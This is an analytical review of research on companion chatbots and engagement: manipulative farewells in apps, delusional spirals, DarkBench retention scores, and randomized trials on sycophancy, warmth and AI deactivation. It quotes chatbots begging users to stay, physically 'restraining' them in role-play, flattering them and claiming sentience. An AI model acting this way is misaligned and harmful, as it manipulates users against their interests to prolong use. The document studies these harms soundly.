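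Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives it a chance to stop them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells such as "gtg" in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets. In some of the datasets, more than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

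If people say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, that average would mean about 4% to 9% of conversations include a manipulative farewell. This estimate is rough because the farewell rates mostly come from other chatbots.

To see whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on those used by the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

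| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physically restrains the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
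| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The apps also used a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, in 3% of manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The increase was up to 14 times, according to the paper's summary, but that is relative to a neutral farewell after which people sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", gained about three messages and 82 seconds. The neutral farewell also gave people nothing to answer. A friendly question about their weekend might have kept them too, so the experiment can't show how much of the delay came from manipulation.

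Curiosity explains much of the hint's effect. In a sample of conversations that continued after the hint, every user showed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to tell them. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a 15-minute conversation, but left enjoyment at about 57. The hint worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so the chatbot didn't need to build a relationship first.

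People who felt angrier sent more messages and wrote more words, but anger didn't explain why they stayed longer. They seem to have replied sharply and then left, like the participant who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Participants rated their feelings afterwards, so these links are less certain than the effect of the chatbot's replies.

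Many people who kept writing after a manipulative reply were just being polite. Of 250 such people, about 43% answered courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving. Those repeated goodbyes would count as extra use in an engagement figure.

### Why a longer session can cost a customer

A person can stay another minute out of curiosity, politeness or annoyance. Whether they open the app next week depends more on what they expect from it, and someone who found the last conversation creepy expects less. In the return model, the clingy reply slightly increases use today but lowers v.

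A small increase in churn could cancel the gain. Jessie's 15-minute conversation lasted 916 seconds in total with the neutral farewell and 942 seconds, or 2.8% more, with begging. If 10% of users normally left each week, every conversation ended with begging, and people talked equally often, a rise in weekly churn to 10.3% would cancel the extra time. The hint about something left to say adds 9%, so churn could rise to 10.9% before total use fell.

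The experiment on intentions suggests that some tactics would lose more users than they keep. Begging raised people's intention to leave from 46 to 70, and physical restraint raised it to 74. But people were reacting to a single exchange in an app they had never used, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might take "please don't leave" as affection. Nobody measured whether real customers left.

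If these intentions are a reasonable guide, a company that judged replies by session length would keep all five tactics, while one that judged them by return rates would drop begging, restraint and demands for an answer. The second company would have no similar reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest without measurably increasing their intention to leave, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell.

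### Romance and claims of sentience in delusional spirals

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 19 people who had talked to chatbots for months while losing touch with reality. One came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

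The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Among messages where the model is known, about 81% involve GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues used another language model to label each message for features such as romantic interest. In a small check, its labels for whether the chatbot expressed romantic interest and whether it claimed to be sentient each matched the majority human label on 19 of 20 messages. Chatbots claimed to be sentient in about 21% of their messages.

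After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. The chatbot's claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations, apparently by more than half.

It is tempting to conclude that romance keeps people talking, but the analysis can't show that. For each feature, Moore and colleagues fitted

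log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (feature present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

When a fraction f of a conversation of L messages is complete, L(1 − f) messages remain. With f held fixed, that number depends only on L. So β₁ mainly measures whether the feature occurs in longer conversations, where length includes the messages before the feature appeared. If romance never prolonged a conversation but only began after 200 messages, shorter conversations would contain no romance, and the formula would still link romance to longer conversations.

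The analysis also doesn't control for differences between people, and two of the 19 supplied 48% of all the messages. Someone who likes both romance and long conversations will have both together in their logs, whatever the chatbot does.

Users may also have prompted the chatbot's behavior. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This pattern is at least as consistent with a chatbot mirroring its users as with one seducing them to keep them talking, though mirroring can still be dangerous to someone who is already losing touch with reality.

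Everyone in the sample had reported harm or had a family member who did, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. We therefore can't infer from the study how often romance or claims of sentience appear in ordinary long conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics may result from excessive use as well as promote it, and they call for research that could establish cause. Even if such research proved that romance prolongs conversations, it wouldn't show that OpenAI had trained its models to prolong them.

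### Inferring a policy from replies

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. This method infers from observed behaviour a reward that would explain it.

They sorted users' messages into five kinds, including distress about events, internal distress and requests for help. They sorted replies into seven kinds, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. The method then estimates a policy π(a|s), the probability that the chatbot gives a reply of kind a to a message of kind s:

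π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the long-run value of that reply under the inferred reward, taking into account what users tend to write next. Advice and a question would be equally likely if their values were equal, but if the question's value were higher by 1, it would be about 2.7 times as likely as advice.

When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data mixed many characters.

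Only the GPT-4.1 data cover the same people over time. Over four weekly conversations, GPT-4.1's rate of follow-up questions to people in internal distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Its rate of replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred the person elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week, but hardly any of that rise came from pushback. We would expect the opposite if GPT-4.1's behavior were geared toward keeping distressed people talking.

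The 110 participants used a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had set up with memory and a minimal system prompt, rather than ChatGPT itself. Users chose which Character.AI and Replika conversations to donate, so some differences between the chatbots may come from differences between the people and situations.

Another reason Replika's questions are hard to interpret is that a question can be a way to keep someone in the app or a part of good listening. Chu and colleagues treat follow-up questions as helpful and a decline in them as worrying. A reward for longer sessions could produce the same behavior as an instruction to be a caring friend.

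The method can't show which of these explanations is correct. Chu and colleagues say that it shows "how systems respond, not why", and can't recover a company's training objective. In their tests, simple counts of which reply followed which kind of message predicted new conversations almost exactly as well overall as the method did. The inferred reward is therefore best understood as a summary of the chatbot's behavior.

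### DarkBench's "user retention"

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts, written with help from language models, to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship with the user, especially ones that misrepresent what a chatbot is. The name is misleading, because the researchers did not measure whether users came back.

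Across 14 models, 77% of replies to the user-retention prompts were scored as user retention. The rates ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Because the prompts were designed to bring out this behaviour, the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Language models scored the replies, although human experts reviewed the results.

*DarkBench+*, the extended version by Liu, Jing and colleagues, tested nearly 40 newer models and found an average rate of 75% in English and 72% in Chinese, the highest of any category. In English, the rate was 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B without its reasoning mode, 80% for GPT-4.1, 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59% for OpenAI's o3 and 41% for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

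These scores depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o scored 84% on the original benchmark but 36% on the English version of DarkBench+, and Llama 3 70B fell from 97% to 65%. DarkBench+ also found sycophancy in fewer than 3% of GPT-4o's replies, although OpenAI had to withdraw an update to that model because it flattered people. The test and the withdrawn update may involve different versions of GPT-4o, but a low score on such a test is little reassurance about a product.

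The most recent results are from MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In emotional conversations with simulated users, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time, and avoided pet names and endearments 13.3% of the time. Each model had six conversations per behaviour, so 1.7% would be one conversation out of 60. The simulated users pushed the models toward bad behaviour, and MIT Media Lab cautions that the scores don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

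Most of these tests send prompts directly to a model through its programming interface, without the system prompt, memory and other features of the consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT's programming interface with the chat interface that people use, and notes that researchers almost never test the latter. De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit has the advantage of testing the apps themselves.

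### Other ways a chatbot could learn to cling

A companion app that begs people to stay may have been trained to do that, but several other processes could produce the same reply.

Role-play is a strong candidate for explaining why some chatbot replies discourage users from leaving. One reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, taken from the app audit, reads "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\*". People who role-play online put actions between asterisks like this, and the training data of a model that has learned from their stories, or from romantic fiction, will include many scenes in which a character begs a lover not to go. Chai trained its early model on novels. On apps that offer many characters, some are also meant to be possessive, and a cheerful goodbye would be out of character for them.

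User demand could increase the behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues chose characters at random from the popular ones shown on screen. If people prefer intense characters, those characters become popular and the audit is more likely to include them. GPT-4o's messages in the conversations were casual and contained no requests for drama, so the demand would have to come from earlier users. An app that promotes its most-used characters would also select for engagement without training a model on it.

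Training on approval is another possible explanation. The model that Kirk and colleagues trained on people's ratings acted more like a friend, although nothing in its training rewarded return visits. General-purpose models also encourage companionship. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, quotes one such model that told the user "I'm grateful for you too", asked what was on their mind and added, "I'm here."

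Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 93% on DarkBench's user-retention category. Its developer, Mistral, can't see whether people return to a copy running on someone else's computer. The model could have picked up retention-seeking behaviour from models trained to encourage return visits, but ordinary training on friendly conversation is a simpler explanation.

Instructions alone can also change a chatbot's behaviour. HumaneBench tested 15 models on 800 prompts about topics such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Most chatbots behaved safely by default (Rumage, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, many scored higher when told to prioritize humane principles, but most became harmful when told to disregard them. A single line in a secret system prompt could therefore produce behaviour that looks like the result of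 training.

The differences between the companion apps aren't clear evidence of a retention objective either. All five apps that used manipulative farewells make more money when people use them more, yet the rate of manipulative farewells ranged from 13.5% to 59%. Chai had the lowest rate, even though it has published a method for choosing replies that keep users talking. It may have changed its method by the time of the audit, and with only five apps the order could easily be due to chance. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulation, but it differs from the others in purpose and design as well as incentives.

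An audit like this should change our minds only a little about a company's objective. Suppose clingy goodbyes would appear in 60% of apps trained on return visits and in 40% of apps trained only on role-play and approval. If we first think an app is equally likely to be either kind, finding clingy goodbyes raises the probability that it was trained on return visits from 50% to 60%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones. If clingy goodbyes drive people away, they might even be less common in apps trained on long-term return, and finding them would then be evidence against that objective.

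A company can be responsible for behaviour it never set out to create. Suppose a model learns clingy goodbyes from fiction, and an engineer proposes a fix. The company finds in an A/B test that the fix shortens sessions, and rejects it. The behaviour came from the training data, but it stays in the product because the company rewards engagement. An outside auditor can't distinguish this company from one that never tried a fix, or from one that trained its model to cling. An auditor with access to the company's internal records could, if those records show which versions it tested and why it rejected them.

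## Randomized studies of users over weeks

Randomized trials can measure how chatbots affect the people who use them, because researchers decide who uses which chatbot or goes without one. Audits only record how the chatbots behave. The worry about retention has three steps: rewarding return visits produces certain behaviours, those behaviours bring people back, and the behaviours leave people worse off. In the trials below, researchers set the chatbot's behaviour themselves or controlled who used it, rather than training it on return visits. Their results are therefore evidence about the third step and, mostly through what people said they wanted, the second. Evidence about the first step comes from training experiments and live tests such as those of Ash.

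### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reported the 13% rise in people's stated likelihood of using a sycophantic model again. In its most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the model instructed to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable.

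People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. They also trusted this version more and rated the quality of its replies 9% higher.

Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Some believed a human had written the reply, but this made no significant difference to how much it swayed them.

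*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* measured these effects after one conversation or one reply, and did not check whether participants later made up with the other person. It compared a chatbot that affirmed people with one that told them they were wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. It had no neutral version, though people often read neutral replies as agreement anyway. The study therefore did not test the choice a company is more likely to face, between a flattering assistant and a balanced one.

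*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* adds a neutral chatbot and a longer study period. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about topics where encouragement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

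People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a small difference (0.20 standard deviations). They didn't spend measurably less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

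In the return model, this would lower a, the value of the best alternative, and so make another visit to the chatbot more likely.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the title suggests. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. Of the four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice over human advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility or on how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

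The "more effortful" part comes from a separate experiment in which 592 people had one conversation each. Those who used the sycophantic version expected making a friend, partner or relative understand them to take slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations). They were predicting a conversation they hadn't had yet, and the researchers did not track this expectation over several weeks.

The same researchers also let 500 people talk briefly to all three versions without labels and choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. This choice is closer to a decision to return than a rating is, but people made it after only three exchanges with each version. Dropout in the three-week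 trial did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, but participants earned a bonus for completing every session, so the trial can't show whether people would keep coming back.

### Varying the dose of friendliness

A prompt can make a chatbot friendly or cold, but it is hard to make one exactly half as friendly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, solved this by changing the model's internal activity. As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a vector v that points from formal replies toward relationship-seeking ones, and added a multiple of it to the activations h of Llama-3.1-70B:

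h′ = h + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers used five versions between these extremes, as a drug trial uses several doses. Users find it harder to undo this kind of change by talking to the model than to override an instruction in its prompt.

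In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or politics. The table compares all the warm versions (λ above zero) with all the cold ones (λ below zero), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
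| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People liked the warm versions better and wanted more of them, but didn't find them more useful. The warm versions also put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

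After four weeks, people given the warm versions were no better off than people given the cold ones. The two groups' emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

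The effect of warmth also changed with exposure. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions were falling by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones were rising by 0.19. If both trends had continued linearly, the cold versions would have become more engaging about twelve sessions later, though the trends might have levelled off instead. A company that compared ratings after one conversation would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions a month later.

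Over the month, people felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, even as they felt less understood. Their sadness rose faster with warmer versions of the assistant. Kirk and colleagues describe this as people continuing to want the assistant while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction.

As one measure of wanting, people could spend extra time at the end of the study saying goodbye to the chatbot, and about 44% did. Here the users chose to prolong the goodbye, whereas in the farewell experiment with companion apps the chatbot prolonged it. Warmth did not consistently raise the rate, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

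Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. One conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship, so the 5.8-point increase seems to require repeated contact. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one, but this comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation and four-week studies.

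They also classified people by whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, which they call a signal of dependency formation. But sadness rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would show both by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

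The randomized comparison is better evidence. About one more person in 23 showed this pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the difference was about one more in 11.

Most measures of liking and wanting peaked at a warmth of around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot's show of emotion off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28. A company that started there, raised warmth in small steps and kept whatever increased attachment would therefore have made its model warmer, but would probably have stopped well short of the begging in the companion-app audit.

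People can also grow closer to a chatbot through repeated use, whatever its design. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them from a survey, or one that had neither. Repeated exposure changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it more than either kind of personalization did. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. If a company added memory and its users then grew closer to the assistant, it could easily credit memory with an increase that would have happened anyway.

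### Why the heaviest users looked worst

People who argue that heavy use is harmful often cite the OpenAI and MIT trial first. In this trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

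People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialized less (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that these coefficients are small.

But participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone having a bad month may well talk for longer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up in week two, which makes them half a point lonelier and leads them to chat for 15 minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month, the heaviest tenth of users are half a point lonelier than everyone else, even if chatting has no effect. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for a later break-up.

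People randomly assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than the 4.4 minutes of people assigned to text. Yet for a given amount of use, they scored slightly lower than text users on loneliness and emotional dependence, so the design that people used longest did not clearly make them the most dependent.

Even this comparison can be biased, because the voice changed how long people talked. If an engaging voice harms people by getting them to talk longer, adjusting for time spent removes that harm from the estimate.

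Loneliness and socializing also fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group had a chatbot, so these changes could reflect the season or the holidays. The trial also included little very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, far less than the people who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

### Two weeks without AI

To learn how the amount of use affects people, researchers have to control it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked for messages sent from other devices.

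Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with giving it up for a day. People also reported more social support and met more people in person. Their working time, mood and general well-being did not change measurably. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered.

About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they shared. In nearly 8% of written answers about their social lives, participants described turning to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking family for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

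Rewarding real usefulness may not protect users as hoped. An assistant that gives someone a good recipe in ten seconds is useful, but it also replaces the phone call they would have made to their mother. This can happen without flattery or pressure, and the user might still think it worthwhile after hearing about the small loss.

The effect on loneliness is modest, and the study's design makes it less certain. Participants knew what they were giving up and may have deliberately spent time with people. They could earn $80 for completing the two weeks but only $5.71 for the single day. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although correcting for this gave similar results. The study also accepted only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, so it left out those who would find it hardest to stop.

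If heavy daily use had caused the loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of that, with an estimated difference by daily use of 0.002. The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. Neither daily use nor account age was randomized, and early adopters may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that habits that changed gradually over years could matter more than minutes of use per day.

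After the break, the two-week group reported less AI use than the one-day group. Usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference. There was no sign of a rebound in either.

### When the payments stop

Most of these trials paid people to take part, so it was hard to measure whether anyone wanted to. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, they asked participants whether they had carried on.

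Of the 65 people in the Replika group who answered, 14 (22%) had continued, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group. At the time of the survey, six people said they were still using Replika and 26 said they were still playing the word game. The samples are small and the answers are self-reported, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot does not make the average person dependent on it. It also suggests that return rate is a poor measure of dependence, since by that measure the crossword would appear to cause more dependence than the chatbot.

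Word games are a demanding comparison, though, because they offer a new puzzle every day and many people already enjoy them. A product could do worse than Wordle and still be habit-forming for some people. If a companion app signed up a million people like these participants, and the same share continued as in the trial, more than 90,000 would still be using it four weeks later. Only six participants continued, so the true share could be half that or twice that.

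Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with 155 people completing it, their study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The effects in the larger trials were mostly between 0.05 and 0.20, so the null result is compatible with them. In the first and second weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

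### People who choose a companion

The finding that warm chatbots made people want more AI companionship is compatible with the finding that most people dropped Replika. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a cold one and asked about feelings and intentions, while the Replika finding is about continued use. Someone can be sad to say goodbye to a chatbot and still not open it again, because a friend, a television series or an early night is more appealing. In the return model, warmth can raise v a little while v + h + c stays below a.

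The products also differed. Kirk and colleagues' participants used a research chatbot whose warm and cold versions were about equally helpful, Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up assistants they relied on for work, and Replika offers mainly company. Someone who doesn't particularly want an artificial friend has little reason to keep using Replika, but could easily want ChatGPT back after two weeks without it.

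The biggest difference is probably who took part. Trials recruit people who agree to use whatever the researchers assign them, while a companion app's users sought it out, and those who didn't like it have left. In Kirk and colleagues' survey before the trial, only 4% of participants, about 80 of 2,028, said they used AI for companionship or emotional support every day. That is too few to change the averages much.

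A trial can find no average harm even if some people suffer badly. If a warm chatbot worsened emotional health by half a standard deviation in one user in twenty and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations. That drop is well within the margin of error of Kirk and colleagues' result, but among a hundred million users it would mean five million people were harmed.

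People who already have an AI companion may bring their attachment to a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had become more like their views of their own companions. The study had no comparison group, so ordinary familiarity could also explain the change. But if users supply much of the relationship themselves, making the chatbot less friendly would protect them less than the steering experiment suggests.

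*Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of people who chose to use these products, also links heavy use to continued use. More intensive interaction at the start predicted nearly double the odds of still using the chatbot at follow-up. Neither using it for companionship nor confiding in it predicted continued use. The study links sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found when they took AI away. But seeing few people may itself lead someone to keep using a companion and to feel worse, so the study can't establish how much harm the companion did.

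All of these comparisons are limited because nobody in the trials used an assigned chatbot for more than about four weeks, roughly one subscription billing period. Ordinary flattery may lose its appeal in that time, as warmth partly did, while a slow loss of contact with other people might barely have begun. The extra benefit that long-standing ChatGPT users got from stopping is consistent with such a slow effect, but separating that effect from whatever made those people sign up early would take a much longer experiment.

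## Measurements that separate useful return from dependence

Suppose Maria and Tom each open an assistant on 25 days a month. Maria has it check her Spanish homework, and her Spanish is improving. Tom has it approve every text message he sends, and he has twice tried to stop. Because they return equally often, even ten years of return data might not reveal the difference between them. An exam taken without the assistant might reveal it, as might asking them whether they use the assistant more than they meant to.

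The table compares nine measures that could help. Useful return and dependence are extremes here, and one person can easily show some of both.

| Measure | How to compute it | Useful return predicts | Dependence predicts | How it can be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns against minutes | Change in active days and in minutes per active day, compared with a control group | More days, with steady or shorter sessions | Longer sessions, or many brief compulsive checks | Spread one answer over several visits |
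| Task completion | Share of tasks finished, checked against an outside record where one exists | Most tasks finished, few repeats of the same problem | Continued use with little finished | Claim success, or steer people toward easier tasks |
| Ratings days later | Ask a random sample to rate a conversation after a week | Ratings hold up | Ratings fall once the mood has passed | Survey only people who are still active |
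| Regret | Share who, weeks later, wish they had acted differently or spent the time elsewhere | Low regret | High regret, but use continues | Avoid any advice that someone could regret |
| Use beyond intention | Actual use minus the use a person planned in advance | Close to zero | A large gap that persists | Persuade people to plan for more use |
| Performance without the assistant | Scores on similar tasks with the assistant switched off, before and after months of use | Stable or better | Worse, in a skill the person wants to keep | Coach people for the test |
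| Contact with other people | Meetings or hours per week, compared with a control group | No fall, or one the person is happy with | A fall the person regrets | Prompt people to send token messages |
| Response to a request to stop | Share of goodbyes the assistant accepts at once, and use over the next day | The session ends, and the person returns with a new purpose | Delays, or a return within minutes | Say goodbye politely, then send a notification |
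| Randomly removing access | Pay a random group to go without, and compare welfare with those who keep it | Things get worse, or the person misses real help | Discomfort at first, then improvement | Stop the test while only the discomfort shows |

Companies already log returns and minutes, so comparing them takes little extra work. After Ash's retraining, its users came back more and their sessions got shorter, which is consistent with useful return. But compulsively checking the app for a minute at a time would produce the same figures.

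Experiments that remove access are expensive, but they are the only measure here that directly compares having the assistant with not having it. Zhao and colleagues found that people were slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI and that their working time didn't measurably change, neither of which usage logs would have shown.

On several of these measures, people who lack alternatives can look dependent. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and diaries from 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it. They worried about relying on a chatbot but kept using it. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

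That person might report unwanted use and little human contact, and so look dependent by two of the measures. But in the return model, the value of their best alternative (a) may have been low before they opened the app. Only a measurement taken at the start can distinguish whether a was already low or the assistant lowered it. Taking the chatbot away could leave such a person worse off, even though they would prefer a human. The study selected people who already used chatbots this way, so it can't show how common their situation is.

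### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists have measured unwanted use of social media in some detail. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) divides addiction into habit formation, where using something today makes a person use it more later, and self-control problems, where a person plans to cut down and then doesn't.

They measured each part in a 2020 field experiment. About 1,900 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, its members were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction therefore remained without payment, which is evidence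 of habit.

Another randomly assigned group could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% used the feature, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone who always stopped when they meant to would have no reason to do.

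Allcott and colleagues combine both results in an economic model and estimate that people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The limits achieved only about half of that reduction. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they may have set limits that were too loose. If the same is true of assistants, comparing people's use with their own plans will understate how much of it is unwanted.

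The 31% figure also doesn't show the large differences between participants. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

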